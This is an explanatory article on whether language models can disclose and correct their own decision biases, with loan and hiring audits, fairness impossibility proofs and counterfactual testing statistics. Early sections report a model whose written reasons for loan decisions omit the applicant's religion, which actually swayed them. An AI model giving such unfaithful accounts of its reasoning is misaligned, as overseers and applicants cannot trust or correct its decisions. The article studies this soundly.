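# Can an AI system disclose and correct its own biases?

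## What it means for a system to disclose its own bias

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can sort job applications, loan files and university admissions. Like human assessors, they can respond to an applicant's sex, name or religion without mentioning it in the reasons they write down. Disclosure is a partial remedy. Even if nobody can remove a bias entirely, someone can report its size as a number that other people can check and act on. It is less clear whether the model itself can do this.

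*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model approved one version and rejected the other. In both explanations, it focused on the debt-to-income ratio, which was identical. It called the ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. It did not cite religion in either explanation.

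Anyone who read just one of these decisions would probably find it sensible, since a high debt ratio is a good reason to refuse a loan. The problem appears only when the two are compared. Even then, one pair proves little, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and may decide the same file differently on two runs. The total across 2,500 applications is better evidence. The versions with a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often than their counterparts, and only 12.4% of the responses in which the decision changed cited religion as a factor.

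### Where the written reasons come from

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. Software builds the answer by repeatedly picking a fragment, adding it to the text and feeding the longer text back in. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes in the same way before its answer. It becomes part of the text the model works from, so it can influence the decision, and on hard problems the model may well need it. But nothing in this process ensures that it lists everything that affected the probabilities. The sentence on religion stays in the input throughout, so it can affect the decision directly or make the reasoning about the debt ratio harsher or kinder.

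A model is first trained to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training process adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both change a model's behaviour a great deal, but neither gives it a record of what causes that behaviour. If the scorer looks only at the final answer, the reasoning can take any form that leads to high-scoring answers. If the scorer also rewards reasoning that reads well, the model learns to write such reasoning, which may or may not be accurate.

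A faithful explanation names what actually influenced the decision, not just something plausible. The reasons given for the loan decision are unfaithful because they leave something out. The debt ratio probably did matter, but it can't explain why two files with the same ratio were treated differently. An explanation can be unfaithful without any intent to deceive, and Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the gap between stated and actual reasons undermines oversight whether or not the model is concealing something.

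### Bias, and bias that someone should object to

From here on, "bias" means a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by an attribute of the input. The word "systematic" excludes noise. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates bias from random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. It also cites an international standard that defines bias as the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth. The definition used here is descriptive and doesn't require a true value for comparison. A model is biased if changing the sentence about an applicant's religion changes how often it approves the loan, even if nobody knows whether the applicant deserved the loan.

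This makes the definition wide enough to count the effect of a lower debt ratio as a bias, since it also shifts decisions systematically, though a lender would worry if that shift were absent. A bias is objectionable if it ought not to affect the decision under some legal or moral standard, which the objector has to name. One such standard from US courts is disparate treatment, which Schwartz and colleagues describe as treating someone less favourably than people in a similar situation because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Favouring borrowers from minority religions is still a preference based on religion, so the direction of the loan result does not excuse it.

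Other cases are less clear. In the same loan tests, two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone. One lender might defend this preference because a formal tone suggests care, while another might object that it penalises people who write in a second language. Measurement can show that the shift exists and how big it is, but not which lender is right. Schwartz and colleagues state that zero risk of bias is not achievable in an AI system, which is much of the practical reason to disclose the bias that remains.

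### Who does the disclosing

People use "transparency" for three quite separate activities, and it is easy to buy one while thinking of another.

Developers document a model's purpose, training and test results, often in a model card or system card. They know more about the training than anyone else, but they don't see every prompt a bank will write, and a document published at release can easily leave out a bias that only appears in one bank's loan process.

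Outsiders can measure a model's bias by building counterfactual pairs (two inputs that differ only in the attribute under test), running both through the model and counting how often the decisions differ. The religion effect was found this way, without access to the model's internals. Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model propose the attributes to test, but their method still misses any attribute that no person or model proposes.

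Or somebody can ask the model. A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own tendencies or decision factors, a decision factor being any attribute that changes the decision when it alone changes. "Does an applicant's religion affect your loan decisions, and by how much?" costs almost nothing to ask, and an open-ended version might surface factors that no tester had listed. It is also the least trustworthy source until someone has compared the answers with measurements. (A chain of thought is not quite a self-report, since the model writes it on the way to a decision and not in reply to a question about the decision. Readers tend to treat it as one anyway.)

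Strictly speaking, a system discloses its own bias only when it reports that bias itself. The report needs to be checked against outside measurements, because otherwise nobody can tell an accurate answer from a fluent guess.

### What a full disclosure contains

A disclosure is a statement of a bias that gives its direction, size and scope and that someone else can check. In full, it names the factor, says which way the factor pushes and how far, marks out the range of cases covered, and gives the uncertainty. The usual measure of size is the effect size, here the rate of favourable decisions with the attribute minus the rate without it, in percentage points. For the loan case a full disclosure might read:

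When Claude Sonnet 4 decides loan applications, stating a minority religion raises the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points compared with otherwise identical applications. This estimate comes from 2,500 synthetic applications, with one decision on each version. The true figure for applications of this kind is probably between about 2 and 5 points. The effect may differ for real applicants, different instructions or other models.

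The range of 2 to 5 points is a rough estimate calculated from the p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ that Arcuschin and colleagues report. This p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if religion made no difference.

The sentence "the model may reflect biases present in its training data" is very likely true, but no result could ever show it to be false. The statement in the box could be proved wrong if someone drew a fresh set of applications, reran the pairs and found no shift, or a shift the other way. It also gives the size of the shift, which helps people decide what to do. A shift of 3.7 percentage points means about 37 more applicants in every thousand get a loan, and a bank might reasonably decide to remove religious information before the model processes the file, though it might not bother if the shift were a tenth of a point.

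The scope of a disclosure is probably the easiest part to get wrong. The test applications were synthetic, and the software that varied them sometimes produced unlikely applicants, such as one with a Hispanic-coded name and a Hindu affiliation. A bank that wants a disclosure for its own customers should rerun the test on applications like theirs instead of reusing this test's result.

Disclosing a bias means describing a pattern across many decisions, while a faithful explanation may cover only one. "Religion counted in your favour" could faithfully explain a single decision, but it doesn't state how large the effect is or which cases it applies to. The 3.7-point figure describes a pattern over thousands of decisions and cannot show whether religion settled any one applicant's case.

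Disclosure also differs from self-correction, in which a model reduces its own bias when it makes a decision. If the bank deletes the religion sentence, or Anthropic retrains the model, the bias may shrink, but the user or the developer has done the correcting. A model that corrects itself reads the sentence and still decides as it would have without it. It could do this without being able to describe the bias, and a model that describes its bias perfectly could still show it. A model might also overcorrect and penalise the group it used to favour. Testing for any of this requires the same counterfactual pairs as before, because a model's promise to ignore religion is just another self-report.

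### The human precedent

Psychologists have encountered the same problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier research and added a series of small experiments. Much as in the loan test, they varied one thing, checked whether behaviour changed, and then asked people why they did what they did.

In the best-known experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then did several tasks, one of which was to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. The students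 explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

People also made the opposite error, citing influences that didn't seem to have affected them. Some students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* with a passage about a baby's messy crib, and others read it without the passage. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

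An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, also reported in the 1977 paper, comes closest to the loan case. Women read the file of a candidate for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the candidate was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the candidate and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the correlation between the reported and real effects was .94. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −.31, .14 and .11. Observers who had never seen the file, and who only said how such details would influence them, were about as accurate as the readers on intelligence and about as inaccurate on the other ratings.

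From this Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons apply a theory, mostly supplied by their culture, about what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than consulting a memory of the process. The theory gives the right answer about credentials, because good ones plausibly make someone seem intelligent. But people never mention a stocking's position on the table, because that isn't a plausible reason to like it. Philosophers and psychologists call this confabulation, which *Stranger than Fiction*, following Coltheart and Turner, defines as answering a question without knowing the answer, instead of saying "I don't know", and without intending to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson also proposed a test that applies directly to machines. A report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.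 Passing the test would show what is now often called privileged access, which is information about oneself that an outside observer lacks.

The evidence was weaker than its fame suggests, as the paper partly acknowledges. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. The candidate experiment compares averages across only five details, so each of its striking correlations rests on five data points.

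Shoppers who say they chose a pair of stockings for its quality may be reporting their decision rule correctly, even when position affected the choice. Newell and Shanks make this argument in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) and trace it to Smith and Miller (1978). Shoppers tend to inspect goods from left to right. If they follow the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last" and the stockings are identical, they will always choose the right-most pair. Position matters only because it sets the order of inspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related complaint, that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that much of the evidence depends on how well researchers measure awareness, but argue that Newell and Shanks understate the case for unconscious influence.

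The objection may well defend the shoppers' explanations, but it does much less to defend the loan model's. Perhaps the sentence about religion changed how the model interpreted the debt ratio, and the debt ratio then settled the decision. The written reasons would then correctly report the last step, but an applicant or regulator would still need to know that a different religion would have produced a different last step.

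Self-reports have proved more accurate in newer experiments. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then state how heavily they had weighed each attribute. On average, the stated weights correlated with the weights inferred from the choices at .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. Observers who saw all the same choices and were paid for accuracy did clearly worse. Nisbett and Wilson had failed to find this advantage over observers.

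The conditions favored accurate reports, however. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every attribute on the list was a respectable reason to pick a home or a film. Nobody had to notice or admit an influence like position or religion. And as *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out, an accurate report can come from inference or a good theory instead of conscious access. For a lender who needs a correct number, the source of the report may not matter much as long as the theory holds. But a model that infers its decision factors could report debt and income accurately and still miss religion, because religion has no role in the usual theory of lending.

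## Deciding whether a bias should be removed or stated

A bank whose model shows the religion effect from the loan test could publish the 3.7-point figure, or it could delete the sentence about religion, which would remove that particular effect. Disclosure is mainly worth pursuing for biases that nobody can remove, or that would do more harm to remove than to keep. People who think some bias is unavoidable often cite a mathematical result from 2016, which is sound but concerns a different kind of bias from the one in the loan test.

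### What the impossibility results prove

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the US on how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had received high-risk ratings nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true.

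Her argument carries over to a lender whose model refuses the applicants it expects to default. Four numbers describe how the model performs in any one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would in fact have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves.
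- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model refuses.

They always satisfy

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is just counting. The model correctly refuses a share 1 − FNR of the defaulters, and the PPV fixes how many wrong refusals come with those correct ones. Dividing the wrong refusals by the number of reliable borrowers gives the FPR. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3:

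| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Defaulters refused | 400 | 240 |
| All refusals | 500 | 300 |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 100 of 500 | 60 of 700 |
| FPR | 20% | 8.6% |

Refusals are correct equally often in both groups, and the model misses the same share of defaulters in each. Yet the model is more than twice as likely to refuse a reliable borrower in group A as one in group B. The bank could equalise these two rates by refusing another 80 reliable borrowers in group B, but then only 63% of its refusals in that group would be correct, and nobody in group A would be better off.

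In the COMPAS data, the reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these rates, and with PPV and FNR equal for both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. So the base rates explain a large part of the gap ProPublica found, though they may partly reflect whom the police arrest.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. It considers three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% do default. Defaulters should have the same average score in both groups, and so should reliable borrowers. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

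Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If x is the average score of defaulters and y is that of reliable borrowers, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold in both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. This holds whether a machine or a loan officer assigns the scores. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) stresses that the result only rules out satisfying the conflicting criteria simultaneously.

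How much this matters depends on how much inequality people will tolerate. The claim in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) that real systems cannot satisfy these measures together "even to an approximation" seems too strong. If the lender demands more evidence before refusing someone in group A, so that PPV there rises to 0.85 and FNR to 0.25, the false positive rate in group A falls to 13.2% and no measure differs by more than five points between the groups. Using a separate threshold for each group may itself count as disparate treatment, however. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that near-equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but "nearly" can allow fairly large gaps.

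In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched systematically for such combinations. They found many when they allowed gaps of up to five points and the base rates were less than 20 points apart. The results on real data were more mixed. In a Taiwanese loan dataset, where the base rates for women and men were 20.9% and 24.2%, they found acceptable selections of every size they tried. In a diabetes dataset with rates of 90.1% and 44.8%, they found acceptable selections only when selecting 5% to 10% of the people. They chose these selections using the true outcomes, so a model that has to predict the outcomes may not find them.

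### Why a model need not react to a name

None of this shows that a model must treat an applicant differently because of a name or a religion. In the setting that Kleinberg and colleagues analyse, the conflict arises even though the scoring rule never has access to a person's group. Error rates are calculated over different people, whose finances differ, whereas a counterfactual pair changes only the name or religion in a single applicant's file. A model could ignore religion, with an effect size of zero, and still have unequal false positive rates because default rates differ between religious groups. A vendor who is asked about the 3.7-point effect therefore does not answer the question by saying that perfect fairness is mathematically impossible.

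A better argument that some of this second kind of bias will survive comes from how language models work. Anthis and colleagues point out that ordinary text is full of personal attributes, and that models can guess an author's age, location and gender from it. Deleting the attributes can also damage the text. In one of their examples, a sentence says that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without Portugal, a reader can't work out that Alice probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. They add that a general-purpose model serves too many populations and uses for anyone to make it fair in all of them, and that fair components do not necessarily make a fair system.

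I think this is a good reason to distrust any claim that a model is free of bias everywhere, but a much weaker reason for a bank to leave an identified bias in one loan process. If the bank deletes the sentence on religion, the model can't react to that sentence. It may still infer religion from a surname or a former employer, so the bank has to test for that too. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, where the problem is more tractable.

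### When a bias is a quantity

Disclosing a bias requires a number, but some biases can't be summarized by one. A single figure means little unless it measures the bias on a particular task and the effect persists in the same direction when the wording changes. The effect also shouldn't depend heavily on the applicant's other attributes.

Wording is the easiest of these to test. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested whether eight models agreed with 200 statements expressing stereotypes, asking in five equivalent ways. The answer changed with the wording in 17.1% of cases. Some of that was noise, since answers changed 6.3% of the time across three identical repeats, compared with 10.5% across three wordings. The larger problem was relying on a single prompt template. With 200 responses per model, an audit that did so missed the benchmark-wide score by 10.6 points on average, compared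 with 1.9 points for an audit spread at random over many templates. These scores measure agreement with stereotypes, so the errors for loan decisions could be smaller, but a 10.6-point error would be large enough to hide a 3.7-point effect.

Some model preferences persist across contexts much more than others. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models to make arbitrary choices and then posed the same choices inside everyday scenarios. When asked for a random butterfly, one model named the monarch every time, and it still did so in 93% of the scenarios. It chose 42 as a random number in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of answers in the scenarios. Across 4,442 such questions and four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences persisted. These were also harder to remove. Further training cut their share by 4.5 points, compared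 with 10.3 points for the preferences that didn't persist. Arbitrary choices like these are very different from lending decisions, but if the same pattern holds there, the biases that are hardest to remove will tend to be the ones stable enough to disclose.

The direction of a bias can be unclear even when every individual study is sound. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. It also cites Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that ChatGPT, when assessing candidates, reproduced the gendered framing of job advertisements in male-dominated fields. If a model favours women for one advertisement and men for another, the average may be close to zero even though both biases are real. The framing of a question can also affect the measured bias. The ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) rejected claims in favour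 of male managers more strongly than they endorsed the reverse claims, so a test that used only one framing would have misjudged the size of the preference.

Sometimes a bias has a consistent direction but varies in size. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how six models' judgements of dilemmas shifted when the prompt identified a person by demographic description. The net effect varied across three rewordings, but shifts against the person clearly outnumbered shifts in their favour in 16 of 18 combinations of model and wording. An honest disclosure of such a bias would give its direction and a range for its size.

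Bias measured on one task also doesn't reliably predict bias on another. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found a strong gender effect when models acted as recruiters and scored how well a job suited a candidate, but a negligible one in a job-seeker version of the task. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that bias in one realistic use was largely uncorrelated with bias in another, and that picking the least biased model by its score on contrived tests worked no better than chance.

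The last condition concerns combinations of attributes. Suppose stating a minority religion raises approval by 10 points for men and lowers it by 2 points for women. With equal numbers of each, the average is a 4-point rise, which describes neither group. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one attribute depends on another, and it is easy to confuse with two separate effects that add up. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman's straight-line distance from the reference person is then 5 points (the square root of 3² + 4²), more than either attribute produces alone. Many audits would flag her as a special case, although the model has only added the two effects.

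Rahul and colleagues instead compared each combination with the sum of its parts. They had 13 open models answer questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people, and on average only 3.0% of 738 pairs of attributes showed an interaction, which is encouraging for stating one figure per attribute. These interactions appeared in the same places when the researchers reworded the prompt, but their direction could change. The study measured traits that models attributed to people rather than lending decisions, so a lender would still need to check the main subgroups in its own decisions.

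### Remove, disclose or refuse

Publishing the size of an objectionable bias does not help an applicant who was denied a loan because of it. If a bias can reasonably be removed, removal should usually come before disclosure. Besides deleting the attribute, a developer can train the model on counterfactual pairs so that its answers stay the same when an irrelevant part of a person's background changes, as *Position* (2026) proposes. A bank may also be able to subtract a bias once it knows how large the bias is.

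Trying to remove a bias by deleting an attribute such as race can backfire, though. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical college that uses teachers' recommendations to predict applicants' grades. If teachers write weaker letters for students of one race, an algorithm given applicants' race can learn that those students do better than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. Deleting race would remove the algorithm's direct response to it, but would also prevent this correction and leave the teachers' bias in place.

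The same paper makes the strongest case for disclosure. People may lie about why they rejected someone or, as Nisbett and Wilson found, may not know. With an algorithm, an investigator can run counterfactual pairs and ask what data it was trained on and what outcome its designers chose to predict. Once the weight on each factor is known, people can argue about whether it is right. Kleinberg and colleagues add that developers must keep the data and design records and make them available, or discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

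Only part of this applies to language models. A bank can run as many counterfactual pairs as it likes, but it usually can't inspect the training data, and the developer probably never chose loan repayment as the outcome to predict. So the bank can learn which details change the model's decisions, but it may not learn why they do.

The main objection to disclosure is that it becomes an excuse for leaving the bias in place. Once a bank has published its 3.7-point figure, it may treat the matter as closed, and the people the bias harms can't do much with the number. Audits carry a similar risk. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a warning by Sloane and colleagues that audits focused narrowly on demographic parity could end up "rubber-stamping" flawed systems. This is a good objection to disclosing a bias instead of repairing it. It is a less convincing objection to disclosure itself,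 because an applicant or regulator who doesn't know the size of a bias has little basis for demanding a repair or checking that one worked. A bank can answer much of the objection by publishing a limit and a date for the next test alongside the figure.

Refusing to deploy a model is sometimes the right choice even when its measured bias is small. Webster audited eight AI platforms used to screen résumés and found that several of the apparently less biased ones could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A model that gives everyone roughly the same score will show almost no effect of race or sex, but it will be useless for hiring. Refusing to deploy a model can also do harm, because someone else then makes the decision. If a loan officer with a larger, unmeasured bias makes it instead, applicants may be worse off. The fair comparison is between the model and whatever process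 would replace it.

### A rule for deciding

A lender or employer could work through the choice in this order:

1. Check that the model can do the task, for instance by seeing whether it separates clearly qualified applicants from clearly unqualified ones. If it can't, don't use it.
2. Name the factor, the decision and the legal or moral standard that the bias would breach. If nobody can name a standard, measure the bias and state it.
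3. If the bias is objectionable, remove it, unless the attribute is needed to correct some other bias. Test again afterwards, because the model may infer what the file no longer says.
4. Measure what remains on the real task, in several wordings and within the main subgroups. If the direction holds, compare the upper end of the range with a limit chosen before the test. Below the limit, deploy the model and publish the range with a date for the next test. Above it, don't deploy.
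5. If the direction changes between subgroups but is stable within each, apply the limit to each subgroup and report them separately. If it changes with the wording, there is no reliable figure to publish, and a model with an objectionable bias of that kind should stay out of the decision.

The law may set the limit in step 4. If it doesn't, there is no formula for choosing one, but the bias of the process that the model would replace is a sensible starting point.

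Step 3 settles the case of religion in the loan test. A lender doesn't need the sentence that mentions the applicant's religion, so it should delete that sentence and check whether names or other details still reveal the religion. The preference for a formal tone is harder to handle, because tone runs through the whole application. If a bank thinks this preference is unfair to second-language writers, it could have every application rewritten in the same style before the model reads it, then measure whether second-language writers still do worse.

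## Measuring how much a factor changes the decisions

A bank has to know how much a factor changes the decisions, whether it removes the factor from its applications or publishes a figure for it. The basic method, which produced the 3.7-point loan result, is to compare counterfactual pairs. The comparison is simple to run, but its results are easy to misread, mainly because language models sometimes change their decisions for no reason.

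### The procedure

1. Choose the attribute and the form in which the model will see it. Gender can appear as a first name, a pronoun or a line reading "Gender: Female", and the size of the effect may depend on which.
2. Collect files like the ones the model will handle in real use, and build a counterfactual pair from each.
3. Run some of the files several times without changing anything, at the settings the bank will use. The share of repeat runs that disagree is the noise level. Measure it for both versions.
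4. Run both versions of every file and count the discordant pairs, meaning the pairs on which the model decides differently. Keep separate counts for each direction.
5. Test whether the split between the two directions is more lopsided than chance would make it.
6. Report the effect size with an interval, and put the noise level next to it.

The numbers in this example are invented, though they give the same effect as the real loan test. A bank has 2,500 pairs of applications, with and without a sentence stating a minority religion:

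| | Approved without the sentence | Rejected without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the sentence | 1,300 | 222 |
| Rejected with the sentence | 130 | 848 |

The model approves 1,522 of the 2,500 applications with the sentence (60.9%) and 1,430 without it (57.2%), so the effect size is 3.7 percentage points. The whole difference comes from the 352 discordant pairs, where the decision changes. The model approves 222 of these applications only with the sentence and 130 only without it, and (222 − 130)/2,500 is also 3.7%.

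McNemar's test uses only those 352 pairs. If religion made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The two counts would then usually differ by no more than a few dozen, because the standard deviation of the difference is √352, or about 19. The actual difference is 92. McNemar's statistic is the square of the difference divided by the number of discordant pairs:

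92²/352 = 24

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 24 or more about once in a million.

If b and c are the two discordant counts and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of the effect is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, which is 0.75 points here. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 2.2 to 5.1 points.

The standard error also determines how large an effect a test can miss. With 2,500 pairs and this many flips, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.1 points. With 100 pairs, the effect would have to be about 10 points for the same chance of detection, so a small audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports the minimum detectable effect alongside its estimates, which is a good thing to require of a vendor.

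### How many flips are chance

In the invented example, 14% of the decisions flipped, but the net effect was under 4 points. A headline claim that religion changes one loan decision in seven could be badly wrong, because some of those decisions might have flipped even if religion had stayed the same.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model's actions change when its input stays the same. They gave a model 16 invented medical cases and ran each one ten times. The model's actions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision the model had no criteria for. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

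They also showed that, for any one file, the expected flip rate between the two versions is the noise level, averaged over both versions, plus the square of the attribute's effect on the probability of approval. Suppose a model approves an application 50% of the time without the sentence and 60% of the time with it. One run of each version will disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. Two runs of the same version will disagree with probability 0.50 without the sentence and 0.48 with it, which averages 0.49. An effect of ten percentage points therefore adds only one point to the flip rate, so a flip rate close to the noise level is poor evidence that a model is fair.

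The invented result could therefore describe two very different models. If decisions flip in about 14% of repeat runs, nearly all the flips are chance, and religion may be giving every applicant a slight push in the same direction. If decisions flip in only 2% of repeat runs, religion must be moving many applications, typically by around 35 points and often in opposite directions. The average effect and McNemar's statistic are the same in both cases. But in the low-noise case, the bank's 3.7-point figure would describe hardly any of its applicants, and the bank should look for what separates the people the sentence helps from those it hurts.

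*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade call-centre workers. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its judgement in 5.41% of counterfactual pairs and 1.33% of repeat runs. DeepSeek-R1 changed its judgement in 10.88% of pairs, but also in 9.00% of repeat runs, so much of its higher rate may be random variation.

McNemar's test remains valid for a noisy model with only one run of each version, because when the attribute has no effect, noise is equally likely to produce a difference within a pair in either direction. But the test can miss real effects that cancel out across applicants, and identifying the affected applicants requires repeated runs of both versions.

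A tester can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machines always gave the same answer to the same input, but the answers of a model they reached over the internet still varied. Taking a majority vote over five runs cut the noise in their main model by 39%. Either change makes the test more sensitive, but the result then applies to a model at temperature zero or to a majority vote of five runs, and the bank may be using neither.

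### Decisions or probabilities

Counting decisions is an inefficient way to detect a change in probability. If the probability of approval falls from 80% to 65% when the religion changes, approval is still the most likely decision, and a single pair of decisions will usually show no difference. Some systems let a tester read the probabilities directly, or the raw scores (logits) from which the model computes them. An effect can then appear in a single application. Estimating the same probability from decisions would take about 100 runs to bring the standard error down to 5 percentage points.

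*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) compared the two kinds of measurement on six models that return a probability for each option instead of written text. The models answered 70 kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient should get a kidney transplant, about people whose stated gender, race and age varied. Five of the six gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men. The differences were between 0.05 and 0.10 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and at most 1.5 percentage points in average probability. Swapping a man for a woman changed the most likely answer in 34 to 110 of 3,150 pairs, depending on the model.

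Log-odds are convenient for statistics but awkward for disclosure, because the same shift changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. A shift of 0.2 takes 50% to 55%, but 95% only to about 96%. A small difference in probability can also become a large one in decisions. When one of Havinga's models had to guess the gender of a child from writing with no clue to it, it gave "girl" an average probability of 59% relative to "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of the cases where its top answer was one of the two. A lender that always acts on the most likely answer would get the larger disparity. Probabilities are therefore good for detecting a bias, but the published figure should come from decisions made at the threshold the lender uses.

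When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning also affects the probability of its decision. Once a model has written three paragraphs on why the debt ratio is too high, for example, the probability of "reject" will often be close to 100%, whatever it was at the start. The tester therefore has to sample many complete answers instead of just reading the probability.

### Measuring many factors at once

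Counterfactual pairs measure one attribute at a time. A factorial experiment varies several independently and estimates a weight for each. A full factorial design uses every combination of their values. When there are too many combinations, a randomized design draws a random sample of them. The analyst then fits a regression:

score = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is 1 if the file has an attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and each weight w is the average change in score that the attribute causes. In real files, education and income are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. A factorial experiment varies them independently, so the weights measure causal effects. Every answer also helps estimate every weight, so the method needs relatively few answers.

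Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, applied this to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They combined 10,800 invented profiles of French software developers with 16 project descriptions, making 172,800 pairs. The model scored each pair from 0 to 10 for the chance of being hired. It did so three times, and only 2.48% of the pairs received different scores. Some of the weights, relative to a well-matched man with a European name and a master's degree, were:

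| Change to the profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the freelance platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree only | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 |

The weights on the two kinds of name were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in scores, and a model that also allowed for interactions explained only 93%, so the weights are a reasonable summary of how the AI system assigned scores.

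Some differences did not show up in the averages. A perfect candidate scored 0.026 points lower with an Arabic name. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for Arabic names, but the penalty for no track record was 0.068 points larger. These results are mixed, so Hoffmann and colleagues overstate them when they conclude that minority candidates are penalised more severely for weak credentials. The differences are also tiny compared with a penalty of 2.25, and would matter mostly between candidates who were nearly tied.

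But near-ties are common when a model ranks people. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the same model rank three profiles at a time, names and education mattered more relative to other attributes. The result also varied by occupation. For writers of search-optimised web content, a field where most freelancers are women, women's names lowered the score on average.

A factorial design gives unusual combinations, such as a beginner who charges €500 a day, the same weight as common ones, so its averages may not hold for a bank's real applicants. Counterfactual pairs built from real files avoid this problem. A bank with time for both could use a factorial experiment to find which factors matter, then use pairs to measure how much those factors change decisions in its own cases.

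### Choosing between two candidates

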